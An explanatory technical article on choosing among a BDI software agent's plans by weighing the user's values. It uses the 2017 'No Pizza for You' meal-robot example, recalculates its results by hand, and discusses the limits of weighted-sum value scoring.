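# "No Pizza for You": choosing a software agent's plans by human values

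## The problem: an agent with several ways to reach a goal

Value-based plan selection is a method for software agents that can reach the same goal in several ways. The agent compares its options by how they affect the values of the person it serves, such as health or sustainability, and carries out the combination that serves those values best. For example, a care robot that has to get an elderly user a meal can fetch pizza from a local shop, buy cheaper pizza from a less sustainable multinational chain, prepare a frozen meal, or make toast. The user most wants pizza, but the frozen meal is the healthiest. Toast is cheap and sustainable, but it has so little nutrition that it is the least healthy option.

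Stephen Cranefield and Michael Winikoff (University of Otago), Virginia Dignum (TU Delft) and Frank Dignum (Utrecht University) used this scenario in *No Pizza for You* (2017) to present their version of the method. The agent's designer writes down how much each plan raises or lowers each value. A constraint solver, a program that searches for the best set of choices under given conditions, then finds the combination of plans that best meets the user's current needs. The researchers were interested in assistive robots and software for vulnerable people, and in how such a system could uphold the values of its user and of society.

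### Beliefs, goals and ready-made plans

The method applies to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a design that grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of humans as planners. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the parts of this design. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the states of the world it aims for, which programmers usually call goals. Intentions are the goals it has chosen to actively pursue, together with the plans it has committed to. Intentions must be consistent with one another, though desires may conflict. These terms come from everyday psychology, but in a running program each refers to a data structure that a programmer can inspect.

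In most BDI systems people write the plans in advance. The robot does not work out from first principles how to obtain a pizza; it looks up a recipe in a library. AgentSpeak is a programming language for writing such recipes, and Jason, as Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, explains, is a well-known interpreter that runs AgentSpeak programs in Java. A simplified plan for walking to the pizza shop could look like this:

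```
+!get_there(Provider)
   : weather(good) & Provider == local
   <- walk_to(Provider).
```

The top line names the plan's goal. The line after the colon is the context condition, which must hold before the agent may use the plan. Here, the agent must believe that the weather is good and that the pizza is coming from the local shop. The arrow introduces the body, a sequence of steps. When the agent takes on the goal of getting there, the interpreter looks for plans with a matching top line, drops those whose context condition fails, and runs one that remains.

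A step in the body can itself be a goal, for which the agent again needs a plan. Drawn out in full, the possibilities form a goal-plan tree. The branches below a goal are alternatives, so the agent needs only one of them (an "or"). The branches below a plan are sub-goals, and the agent has to achieve every one, in order (an "and"). The tree for the meal, with some detail left out, runs as follows:

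```
goal: user eats
  plan: have a meal
    goal: choose a meal
      plan: pizza
        goal: choose a provider
          plan: multinational chain
          plan: local shop
      plan: frozen meal
      plan: toast
    goal: prepare the meal
      plan: have pizza
        goal: get the pizza
          plan: from the chain
          plan: from the local shop
            goal: check the weather
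            goal: get there
              plan: walk
              plan: drive
      plan: make the frozen meal
      plan: make toast
    goal: consume the meal
      plan: eat pizza
      plan: eat the frozen meal
      plan: eat toast
```

Choices in separate branches depend on each other. An agent that chooses toast under the first sub-goal must not fetch a pizza under the next, and it can walk only if it chose the local shop several steps earlier. Context conditions and shared variables enforce these links. The "choose" goal sets the food and the provider, and the later goals read them.

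### Who makes the choice

A programmer can write context conditions so that only one plan fits in any given situation. The documentation for Jason has an example with two plans for the same event, one for numbers below three and the other for three and above. Several dinner plans can fit at once, because on an ordinary evening pizza, a frozen meal and toast are all possible.

AgentSpeak has no rule for such cases. According to *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans* (Padgham and Singh, 2013), platforms that implement languages of this kind commonly choose plans by their order in the code. Jadex is one of these platforms. According to its guide, *Chapter 9. Plans*, every plan has priority zero by default, and the system takes applicable plans in order of appearance. A robot built this way would serve the same meal every evening, the one its programmer listed first, until that plan became inapplicable.

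Programmers who want more control can write a selection function. It can encode any reasoning, but Padgham and Singh object that the reasons then sit inside procedural code, where neither a user nor another program can examine them. The other common workaround is to tighten the context conditions. In Padgham and Singh's travel example, an agent should normally fly between two cities but take the train for distances under 500 kilometres. A programmer can get this result by adding "distance over 500" to the conditions of the flight plan. But if the train is full, the agent can't fall back on flying, because the new condition rules out short flights instead of ranking them below the train. BDI agents recover from failure by trying another applicable plan, so this workaround weakens one of the design's main strengths.

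Cranefield and colleagues accept that a fixed order, or a built-in criterion such as speed or cost, usually works for an agent whose goals all concern one type of situation. But they had in mind companion robots and health coaches, whose tasks are largely unrelated. An ordering tuned for meals doesn't help such an agent decide about transport.

### What the authors mean by a value

"No Pizza for You" treats values as generic, so eating well, exercising and avoiding stress all contribute to health. Values also allow comparison, since a salad is healthier than a pizza. The paper can therefore use values as scales for measuring the effects of actions, though it acknowledges that the measurement is indirect. Wealth, for instance, includes assets other than money, but the money someone owns is a usable approximation.

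"No Pizza for You" relies on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz for its account of how values relate to each other. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) distinguishes ten broad values that are likely to be universal, among them security, power, benevolence and hedonism, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbours on the circle are compatible, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Two oppositions organise the circle. Openness to change opposes conservation, which here means order, security and tradition. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own interests and success, opposes self-transcendence, which is concern for the welfare of others. People differ in how they rank the values. The number ten is not essential, and Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into nineteen values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

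According to Schwartz, a person can hold values that are opposed on the circle by pursuing them through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Cranefield and colleagues turned this into a stricter requirement on their model, that conflicting values cannot both be important at the same time. The calculation itself does not use the circle, so the designer has to choose numbers for the plans and goals that respect the oppositions.

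"Self-transcendence" is too abstract to rank pizzas by, so Cranefield and colleagues adapted a values hierarchy from Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes three levels: values, norms that spell out what a value requires in a given context, and design requirements. An engineer can work down from the values, or start from a requirement and ask why anyone would want it. The adapted hierarchy runs from abstract values through concrete values to goals. At the top is the robot's own main value, supporting the user. Below that are the user's self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, followed by four concrete values: following the user's decision, and the user's health, wealth and sustainability. Each concrete value leads to a goal. Health, for example, leads to serving a healthy meal.

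Van de Poel, whose account the method uses, distinguishes what people consider important from what is morally valuable, and argues that designers should scrutinise the values people report before building them in. But the meal robot example uses its user's values without this scrutiny. One of its four concrete values, following the user's decision, appears in the goal-plan tree as "Desire", a measure of how much the user wants each meal. A designer could include only values that survive moral scrutiny, but the method doesn't require this.

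He also lists several ways of dealing with values that conflict. One is to put them on a common scale and look for the best total, as the 2017 method does. Another is to set a minimum for each value and accept any option that meets them all. At dinner, for example, a large gain in enjoyment can make up for a loss of health on a common scale, but a minimum for health would rule out some meals however much the user wanted them.

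### The case for choosing by values

Cranefield and colleagues give two reasons for building on values, and the first is stability. They read research on values as indicating that people share a common set and differ mainly in their priorities, and that values change relatively little over a lifetime. Values that stable can link otherwise unrelated decisions. In their example, a person who is trying to lose weight eats cake on his birthday. He is balancing one day's enjoyment against long-term health, though the choice looks inconsistent. Health still matters in his other decisions that day, including ones that a rule about food would not cover. For example, it would be better for him to walk to the shop for the cake than to drive.

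The psychological evidence supports this argument only with a qualification, because values may be stable while their influence on behaviour varies. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) describes this influence as subject to the constraints and opportunities of the situation, and links a value to behaviour when something makes the value salient. An agent that applied one fixed ranking everywhere would therefore be a poor model of a person. The 2017 design avoids this by keeping the list of values and the level of satisfaction wanted for each constant, while the weight of a value depends on the current goal and on how well the user's life currently satisfies that value. "No Pizza for You" also doesn't claim that people consult their values for every decision. Many decisions follow norms and longer-term goals, and values affect these decisions indirectly because people often chose the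 norms and goals based on their values.

The other reason for using values is that they help a robot explain its decisions. A robot that can cite the user's health both for the frozen meal and for the walk to the shop gives the user one idea that explains both decisions. "No Pizza for You" argues that with a handful of such ideas, a user can form a picture of the system, predict what it will do and come to trust it, which would be much harder with a separate rule for every situation. This argument was untested in 2017. The paper left the mechanism for producing explanations to future work, and evidence on which explanations people prefer came from later studies.

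### Earlier proposals, and what was new

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney had added values to BDI agents more than a decade earlier, in *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions* (2005). Their value functions assign a number between −1 and 1 for how far satisfying a desire promotes a value. The agents settle conflicts by argument. In the main example, a diabetic man without insulin considers breaking into another diabetic's house to take some of hers. Whether the argument for doing so prevails depends at first on whether the audience ranks life above property.

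In *Reasoning about Preferences in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Visser, Thangarajah and Harland let users state preferences that guide an agent's choice of plans. They published a fuller version with Frank Dignum in 2016. Cranefield and colleagues describe their value annotations as similar to the preference annotations in that work.

The arithmetic in *Softgoal-based Plan Selection in Model-driven BDI Agents* (Nunes and Luck, 2014) comes closer still. A softgoal is a broad objective, such as saving money, that a plan can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. Nunes and Luck point out that decision-making research calls this a value. For each plan, their agent multiplies the expected contribution to each softgoal by that softgoal's current weight and adds up the results. It then chooses the plan with the highest total.

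That procedure compares the plans for one goal at a time, which is a limitation in the meal scenario. In the robot's tree, the plans for choosing a meal affect only the user's desire. The robot spends the money when it prepares the meal, and most of the effects on health come when the user eats it. Preparing and eating are separate sub-goals in separate branches. Nunes and Luck let a plan inherit contributions from its own sub-goals, averaged over the plans that might achieve them, but preparing and eating are not sub-goals of choosing. An agent that scored the first choice by itself would therefore pick pizza whenever desire carried any weight, without accounting for the later effects on money and health.

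Cranefield and colleagues added a way to make all these choices together. Their solver considers the whole tree below a goal, keeps only combinations in which the later steps fit the earlier ones, and compares the combined effects on every value. They say they used constraints, which the 2016 work on preferences had not needed, because of these dependencies between different parts of the tree. The comparison also depends on how far each value currently falls short of its target, an idea they took from a 2013 simulation model by Gennaro Di Tosto and Frank Dignum. Because the solver is outside the agent, a programmer can add the method to a Jason program without changing Jason.

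## Building the agent: from value annotations to a chosen plan

Most of the work of building a value-based agent happens before it runs. The designer assigns numbers to the plans and describes what the user needs, and a preprocessor turns the program into a set of constraints. Whenever the running agent reaches a goal that the programmer has marked for value-based choice, it calls a solver and carries out the plan the solver selects.

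### Putting numbers on the plans

A value annotation is a list of the changes that a plan makes to the user's values. Cranefield and colleagues give the meal plans these annotations:

| Plan | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose pizza from the chain | +20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose pizza from the local shop | +20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the frozen meal | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
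| Choose toast | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Get the pizza from the chain | 0 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Walk to the local shop | 0 | +4 | −20 | +10 |
| Drive to the local shop | 0 | 0 | −20 | +7 |
| Make the frozen meal | 0 | 0 | −7 | +15 |
| Make toast | 0 | 0 | −1 | +20 |
| Eat pizza | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat the frozen meal | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat toast | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The designer has to choose these numbers, and the method includes no procedure for doing so. Each one involves a judgement. For example, walking and driving to the local shop are given the same cost to the user, which ignores the cost of petrol. The four values also need comparable scales, because the solver later adds their results together.

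People who share a value may disagree about whether an act promotes it. In *Simulations with Values*, a framework for simulated societies, Heidari, Jensen and Dignum describe two people who both care about the environment. One buys an electric car because of its low emissions. The other thinks the chemicals in the batteries make electric cars worse than petrol ones, and takes public transport. A designer who serves both would need two sets of annotations.

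When a plan has an annotation, the solver treats it as the plan's whole effect and ignores everything below it in the tree. That is why the price of the local pizza, 20 points of wealth, appears on both the walking plan and the driving plan. If the designer put it on the plan above them, "from the local shop", the solver would ignore the four points of health for walking. The part of the tree below an annotated plan also can't set any variables, so it is safest to annotate only the lowest plans. If a plan with sub-goals also has an effect of its own, the designer can move that effect into an extra sub-goal with a single annotated plan.

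The earlier preference system does not have this problem. Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015) explain in *Preference-based reasoning in BDI agent systems* that a programmer can annotate plans at any level, and that the system combines a plan's own properties with those of its sub-goals.

The tree must also be finite, so no plan may lead back to its own goal. For example, a designer can't write a plan that serves a meal and then, if the user is still hungry, returns to the goal of feeding the user. Any such repetition has to go outside the part of the program that the solver handles.

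### Describing what the user needs

For each value v, the designer sets a target T(v) for the level of satisfaction the user should have. The value state, S(v), is the current level on the same scale. Someone who has gone without coffee for a long time might have a low value state for hedonism, which makes a pleasant experience more urgent. To keep the model simple, Cranefield and colleagues hold the targets constant for the life of the agent.

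Value states decay, because satisfaction fades if nobody does anything to renew it. The designer chooses how fast. Heidari and colleagues model each value as a water tank that holds 100 units and loses 5 at every time step. Their simulation of a fishing village has four steps a month, so a full tank would empty in five months if nothing refilled it. The 2017 model allows any pattern of decay but applies the same one to every concrete value. This suits the pleasure of a good meal, which fades by itself, better than it suits money in the bank, which doesn't.

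The designer also decides how the agent keeps S(v) up to date after it acts. The agent could add the changes predicted by the annotations, but then any errors in them will build up. For some values it could measure something instead, such as the user's bank balance.

Salience, sal(v, g), is how much value v matters to goal g. The designer gives a figure for each pair. Salience and shortfall together determine the current importance of a value:

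```
CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

f(x) = (max{x, 0})²
```

The function f replaces a negative gap with zero and squares a positive one. Suppose that every target is 100 and every salience is 1. A value at 110 has an importance of zero, a value at 90 has an importance of 100, and a value at 50 has an importance of 2,500. Satisfied values therefore don't count, and large shortfalls dominate. Adding ten points to each value leaves the first one's importance at zero but reduces the second's by 100 and the third's by 900, so the agent gains nine times as much by raising the third value as by raising the second. The value at 110 can lose ten points and still have an importance of zero, but it counts again if it falls below its target.

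Squaring makes the choice of units matter. If a designer switched from dollars to cents, every wealth figure would grow a hundredfold and the importance of wealth would grow ten-thousandfold, unless the designer reduced the salience of wealth to compensate.

The method accepts other functions for f, including ones with a threshold, and the choice affects what the agent does. Heidari and colleagues measure a shortfall as a proportion of the level wanted, so a value at 40 with a wanted level of 80 is as urgent as a value at 10 with a wanted level of 20. With equal saliences, the squared formula gives the first value sixteen times the importance of the second. Their agents also start with the most urgent value and keep only the actions that promote it, whereas the 2017 solver weighs all the values at once.

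### Turning the tree into constraints

The preprocessor translates the goal-plan tree into constraints that any solution must meet. For each goal, the solver has one switch per plan and must turn on exactly one. The goal's value changes are those of the chosen plan, whose context condition and variable settings must hold. If a plan has no annotation, its value changes are the sum of its sub-goals' changes.

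The "choose a meal" branch shows how this works. The four numbers in brackets are the changes to desire, health, wealth and sustainability:

```
choose a meal: switch on exactly one
   pizza:   change = change for "choose a provider"
            food = pizza
   frozen:  change = (10, 0, 0, 0)
            food = frozen, provider = home
   toast:   change = (5, 0, 0, 0)
            food = toast, provider = home

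choose a provider: switch on exactly one
   chain:   change = (20, 0, 0, 0), provider = chain
   local:   change = (20, 0, 0, 0), provider = local
```

Suppose the solver selects pizza and then the local shop. The provider goal gets the change (20, 0, 0, 0) and sets the provider to "local". The pizza plan has only this sub-goal, so its sum is also (20, 0, 0, 0), and the "choose a meal" goal gets the same change. The constraints for preparing and eating the meal then use the variable settings pizza and local.

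Taken literally, the constraints printed in "No Pizza for You" are mistaken because they require exactly one plan for every goal in the tree, even goals on branches the agent won't follow. The frozen meal requires the provider to be "home", but the goal "choose a provider" still needs one of its two plans, which set the provider to the chain or the local shop. The provider can't have two values, so no solution can include the frozen meal, and toast fails for the same reason. Cranefield and colleagues report situations in which their solver chose each of these meals, so their program must have avoided the clash in some way the paper doesn't describe. One fix is to require a plan for a goal only when the solver has selected the plan above it.

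The shared variables are one reason for using a solver. The simplified tree has four ways to choose a meal, five ways to prepare one and three ways to eat one, which makes 60 combinations. Even in good weather, only five of these combinations have choices that are compatible with each other.

The formula for importance is another reason not to give each plan a fixed score, because a plan's value depends on the other plans in the combination. Suppose that health is ten points short, and that each of two sub-goals has a plan that adds ten points. Either plan is valuable by itself, but once the agent has chosen one, the other adds no further value.

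Visser and colleagues left this kind of interaction to future work. They pointed out that a travel agent that first satisfies a preference for expensive accommodation may have no money left for the user's preferences about transport. But they also had reasons not to work out whole courses of action in advance. The number of possibilities grows quickly with the size of the tree, and a BDI agent is supposed to adapt as it runs. Cranefield and colleagues accept more looking ahead, though their solver only selects from plans that people have already written. The preprocessor generates the constraints once, before the agent runs.

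### Finding the best combination

The solver looks for the combination that leaves the smallest total importance after the plans have taken effect. If Δ(v) is the total change that a combination makes to value v, the solver minimises this sum over all the values:

```
Σ sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − (S(v) + Δ(v)), 0})²
```

The printed version has S(v) where this one has S(v) + Δ(v). The printed S(v) must mean the value state after the plans, because the state before them is the same for every combination and so gives no reason to prefer one over another.

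Salience is set for each goal, and "No Pizza for You" discusses a case in which wealth is highly salient to preparing the meal. But the formula has only one goal, g, while the solver works on a whole tree of goals. The most natural reading is that g is the top goal, "user eats". Under this reading, a salience for the preparation sub-goal has no effect when the agent plans the whole meal. Adding it to the formula would not be simple, because the squared shortfall depends on all the plans together and can't be split into separate parts for preparing and eating. A designer who follows this reading needs one list of saliences for each goal at which the agent calls the solver.

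Some facts are still unknown when the solver runs. The plan for the local shop begins with a check on the weather, and the designer has to supply probabilities for the possible answers, here 50% good and 50% bad. The preprocessor copies the rest of the plan once for each answer. In good weather the agent can walk or drive, and in bad weather it can only drive. If the solver picks walking for good weather, it averages the changes for the two cases:

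```
0.5 × (0, 4, −20, 10) + 0.5 × (0, 0, −20, 7) = (0, 2, −20, 8.5)
```

It then uses this average as the effect of getting a pizza from the local shop. If the agent chooses the local shop, it checks the weather and solves the rest of the problem again using the actual weather. The method handles such checks only at the start of a plan, so the solver can't allow for the robot discovering halfway through cooking that an ingredient is missing.

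### Running the chosen plan

In the program, the designer writes VBR(G), for value-based reasoning, wherever the agent should choose by values how to achieve goal G. The preprocessor replaces this with two steps:

```
.callSolver(Choice);
!G[choice(Choice)]
```

The first step runs the solver and stores its answer in Choice, which holds the number of the selected plan for each goal. The second step takes on the goal with the answer attached. Jason calls this attached information an annotation as well, but it has nothing to do with the value annotations on plans. The preprocessor also rewrites every plan that could play a part in achieving G. If a plan is number i among the plans for goal g, with context condition c, it becomes:

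```
+!g[choice(Choice)]
   : ((not .ground(Choice)) | Choice[g] = i) & c
   <- P'.
```

The new test lets the plan run if the solver chose it, or if Choice has no value because nobody called the solver. P' is the original body with the solver's answer attached to each sub-goal, so the choices are passed down the tree. All of this is ordinary Jason code, so the interpreter doesn't need to be modified. In a BDI language without Jason's annotations, a programmer can get the same effect by adding a copy of each plan with an extra argument.

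The disadvantage of preparing everything in advance is that the plans can't change while the agent is running. If someone gave the robot a plan for making soup, the solver couldn't use it until the programmer ran the preprocessor again.

The added test also makes the agent less flexible. If the local shop turns out to be closed, the agent can't substitute the plan for the chain, because that plan's number doesn't match the solver's answer. The goal fails, and the agent needs a recovery plan. Cranefield and colleagues specify that this plan should adopt the goal again without the solver's answer attached, since otherwise the agent would still be limited to the choice that failed. The agent can then try any applicable plan, but it no longer chooses by values. It uses Jason's ordinary selection, so it might pick whichever meal comes first in the file.

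A designer could instead have the recovery plan call the solver again. But with the same numbers and beliefs, the solver could return the choice that just failed, so the constraints would have to include a condition such as the shop being open. The system of Visser and colleagues handles this better because it makes each choice when it comes up. In one of their tests, the agent tries to buy three different backpacks and fails each time. After each failure, it ranks the remaining luggage again, and it ends up with a travel bag rather than a suitcase because this user cares more about a low price than about size.

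### Values that pull against each other

Under the 2017 rule, opposed values, such as achievement and benevolence, must not both be important at once. This is hard to enforce because a value's importance changes with its shortfall. If the agent neglects two opposed values for long enough, both will decay and become important. The only sure way to prevent this is to give one of them a salience of zero for the goal in question, which removes it from consideration.

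Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) explain in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* that, in Schwartz's theory, people can't promote opposed values in a single act. But the solver plans a series of acts. A meal involves choosing, fetching and eating, and a person could serve one value through their choice of shop and an opposed one through their choice of food.

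The rule probably suits some users better than others. Adults tend to have value priorities that resemble Schwartz's circle. In *Value incoherence precedes value change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) followed 7,126 children and adolescents, some of whom rated contrasting values as similarly important. The less a young person's ratings fitted the usual structure, the more those ratings changed later. The designer of a health coach for teenagers should therefore be wary of the rule, and of keeping any numbers fixed for years.

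Heidari and colleagues, including one of the 2017 authors, use a looser version. Each value has an importance from 0 to 100, and the figures for two opposite values must add up to roughly 100. With their preferred setting, if universalism is at 70, power can be anywhere from 20 to 40. Both can also be at 50, so the agent can take a moderate interest in each.

Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, borrow the idea of a value state but define conflict differently. Two values conflict if an action, in a particular situation, raises one and lowers the other. Suppose someone who values both frugality and quality buys a flimsy plastic table for $100 instead of a sturdy wooden one for $200. The purchase raises frugality and lowers quality, so the two values conflict. If the shop takes half off the price of the wooden table, buying it raises both values,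 and they no longer conflict. An earlier paper by Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019), assumed that agents never pursue conflicting values in one action, and mentioned only in a footnote that a conflict might depend on the context.

This definition fits the meal annotations well. Wealth and sustainability conflict when walking to the local shop, which lowers wealth and raises sustainability, but not when getting pizza from the chain, which lowers both. The numbers on the plans already record each conflict, so the solver can weigh the gain against the loss without a general rule about which values are opposed. However, the definition depends only on the direction of each change, not its size. Making toast lowers wealth by one point and raises sustainability by twenty, and that counts as a conflict just as much as an even trade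 would.

Chhogyal and colleagues keep a separate class of "inherently conflicting" values, which move in opposite directions whenever an action affects them. In their example, a legislator who votes for a higher tariff promotes a regulated economy at the expense of a free market one. They find it hard to think of such a natural opposite for a value like a healthy lifestyle. The 2017 rule makes most sense for inherently conflicting pairs, because every plan that serves one value sets the other back.

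## The meal example recalculated

Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on the meal scenario. They generated the constraints in MATLAB, solved them with the commercial optimiser MOSEK, and described four situations, each with a different meal as the best choice. The problem had 194 variables and 370 constraints, and the solver took an average of 0.2324 seconds over 10 runs. The test used one invented scenario and no users, so it does not show whether people would agree with the robot's choices. The researchers left larger problems to future work.

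The example is small enough to check by hand. The recalculation below is not in the 2017 paper. It confirms two of the four reported choices and supports a third only under a condition that the paper doesn't state. It contradicts the fourth, which is the only case the paper reports with full numbers.

### What each meal changes

A meal's total effect is the sum of the changes from choosing, preparing and eating it. For the local pizza, for example, the trip adds 2 points of health on average and eating takes away 5, which leaves −3. The totals for all four meals are:

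| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Chain pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

These totals match those that Cranefield and colleagues report, so the problem is not in the annotations or the addition. The choice depends on the user's needs because no meal is at least as good as another on all four values.

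### The case that does not work out

In the case with full numbers, all four values have equal salience and a target of 100. Desire is at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. Cranefield and colleagues report that the best choice is the local pizza.

Their formula squares the shortfall that each value would have after the meal and adds up the results. With every salience set to 1, the scores are as follows, and the lowest total is the best:

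| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 0 | 40² = 1,600 | 27² = 729 | 65² = 4,225 | 6,554 |
| Toast | 0 | 60² = 3,600 | 21² = 441 | 60² = 3,600 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | 0 | 53² = 2,809 | 40² = 1,600 | 71.5² = 5,112.25 | 9,521.25 |
| Chain pizza | 0 | 55² = 3,025 | 30² = 900 | 85² = 7,225 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal ranks first by a wide margin, and the local pizza comes third. The total before the meal is 9,300, so by this measure either pizza leaves the user worse off than before.

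Changing the saliences would not produce the reported result. Desire is already above its target, so the pizza's extra 10 points of desire make no difference. The frozen meal is better on the other three values, health, wealth and sustainability. With any non-negative saliences, the local pizza can at best tie, and only if those three values all have a salience of zero. Replacing the square with another function would not produce the reported result either, as long as satisfied values still count as zero and a larger shortfall never counts for less.

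The cause of the mismatch is unknown. The program may have used a different objective from the printed one, or the printed value states may be wrong. The local pizza does win if desire is at 20, health at 80, wealth at 110 and sustainability at 50:

```
local pizza:  60² + 23² + 10² + 41.5² = 5,951.25
frozen meal:  70² + 10² +  0² + 35²   = 6,225
```

Chain pizza scores 7,250 here and toast 7,425. This user badly wants a treat and can afford it. The four numbers are the same as in the printed case but are assigned to different values. Of the 24 possible assignments, this is the only one in which the local pizza wins. The order may therefore have been mixed up, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

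### The other three cases

For the other cases, Cranefield and colleagues describe how important the values are but give no value states or saliences. A reader can check these cases by treating importance as a fixed weight, multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results. In this version, the agent chooses the plan with the highest total.

The first of these cases gives all four values equal importance, and the reported choice is the frozen meal. With equal weights, the frozen meal scores 28, toast 14, the local pizza 5.5 and the chain pizza 0, so the result holds. It also holds under the squared formula if all four values have equal salience and are at 50.

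However, equal importance as the paper defines it is not quite enough. Suppose that desire, health and sustainability are each 10 points short with a salience of 1, and wealth is 1 point short with a salience of 100. Each value then has a current importance of 100. But the frozen meal would raise wealth's shortfall to 8 points, for a score of 6,400, while toast scores only 825. Current importance measures how serious a shortfall is now, but is a poor guide to how fast it would get worse.

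The paper also reports that the agent chooses toast when wealth overrides everything else. This is correct because toast costs 1 point of wealth and every other meal costs at least 7.

The remaining case is less straightforward. Cranefield and colleagues report that the chain pizza is best when wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter, and they attribute this to its lower cost. It is cheaper than the local pizza, but the frozen meal is cheaper still. If d, h and w are the weights of desire, health and wealth, the chain pizza beats the frozen meal only if:

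```
20d − 5h − 10w  >  10d + 10h − 7w

which simplifies to:   10d > 15h + 3w
```

More weight on wealth makes the condition harder to satisfy. If desire and health have equal weights, it can never hold. If wealth has more weight than desire, as in the reported case, health must have less than half the weight of desire. For example, weights of 10 for desire, 2 for health and 15 for wealth give the chain pizza a score of 40, while the frozen meal and toast each score 15. The reported choice is possible only for a user who cares much more about enjoying the meal than about health.

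### Some losses should not be for sale

In all these calculations, a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. That is reasonable for price and enjoyment, but not for an allergy. Suppose a meal contains something the user is allergic to, and the designer records this as a loss of 30 points of health. If the user's health is 30 points above its target, the loss adds nothing to the score. A larger penalty would reduce this risk, but a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh it.

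Recent work on AI systems in general raises the same concern. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a weighted sum treats every loss as one that can be offset, and that some requirements should instead be constraints that override preferences. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that when rewards are added up, a high score on one dimension can hide a critical violation on another. Squaring the shortfalls doesn't rule out any plan either. Weighted sums remain common, however. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to represent each agent's value system.

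A BDI designer can already use a context condition to rule out a plan. If the plan for choosing pizza requires that the user has no allergy to the ingredients, the solver can't select it for a user who does. Jason's ordinary selection also checks the condition, so the user is still protected when the agent falls back on it. The condition should go on both the plan for choosing the meal and the plan for eating it. Otherwise, the fallback could have the robot fetch a pizza that it then can't serve.

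Strict conditions can also exclude every meal. The goal then fails and the user doesn't eat, so the designer needs a safe plan that is always available or a way to call for help.

### What is a point worth?

In the recalculation, one point of health counts the same as one point of wealth or sustainability because they all have the same salience. The meals differ by up to 25 points on sustainability, 20 on health, 19 on wealth and 15 on desire. Whether the 25-point difference in sustainability should matter more than the 20-point difference in health depends on what the designer meant by a point.

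*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the British government's Green Book on appraising policies, warns that a unit on one scale need not equal a unit on another. It recommends "swing weighting", in which people compare the gaps between the best and worst options on each criterion, give the most significant gap a weight of 100, and rate the others against it. The robot's designer could ask the user which matters more, the difference in health between toast and the frozen meal or the difference in price between the local pizza and toast. The answers would help set the saliences, provided the designer also fixes the starting state, because a value's importance depends on its shortfall.

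Adding up separate scores also assumes that the trade-off between two values doesn't depend on a third. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends listening for people who answer "it depends". A user might pay extra for a meal they really want, but only if it is healthy. The 2017 formula can't represent that preference, because it calculates each value's shortfall separately.

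Better weights would not answer a deeper objection. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that a single score presupposes that one option is better or that the two are equal, whereas people sometimes find neither to be true. If a user can't choose between pizza and the frozen meal because they are exactly equal, a small discount on the frozen meal would settle the matter. If the user still can't choose after the discount, the options are incommensurable rather than equal. The solver can't represent this, and would treat the discount as decisive.

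### Averages and risk

The solver averages over the weather before it squares the shortfalls, which gives the local pizza a score of 9,521.25 in the printed case. The actual score is 9,101 if the robot walks and 9,954 if it drives, for a mean of 9,527.5. The difference of 6.25 is too small to change the ranking here, but it grows with the square of the spread between outcomes. For a user whose health is at 50, a meal might have an even chance of raising or lowering health by 20 points. Because the average change is zero, the solver would give it a health score of 2,500, the same as a meal that is certain to leave health unchanged. The two real outcomes score 900 and 4,900, with a mean of 2,900.

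Whether that is a mistake depends on the user's situation. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes between scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of individual outcomes. In its example, the benefit is the product of two objectives. One policy has the higher average on both, but its product is zero in every run. That policy is better if only the long-run averages matter, but worse if each run has to succeed by itself.

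Meals involve both kinds of concern. A user's spending evens out over a month, but eating healthy meals afterwards doesn't make a dangerous meal safe. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for an employer who schedules work with toxic substances. A single day's dose can harm a worker, and so can a month's total or years of low exposure. The paper argues that each existing method handles one of these timescales, while a responsible employer has to consider all of them.

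The fix for the robot's weather check is fairly simple. The preprocessor already copies the plan for each answer, so the designer could calculate the full score for each kind of weather and average those scores. But with several uncertain facts, the number of cases would grow quickly.

### Checks before the robot serves dinner

The most basic check is to recalculate a few cases by hand. The meal example has only five courses of action, so a spreadsheet would have exposed the mismatch. For a larger tree, a designer could check a sample of situations, including some where a value is already above its target.

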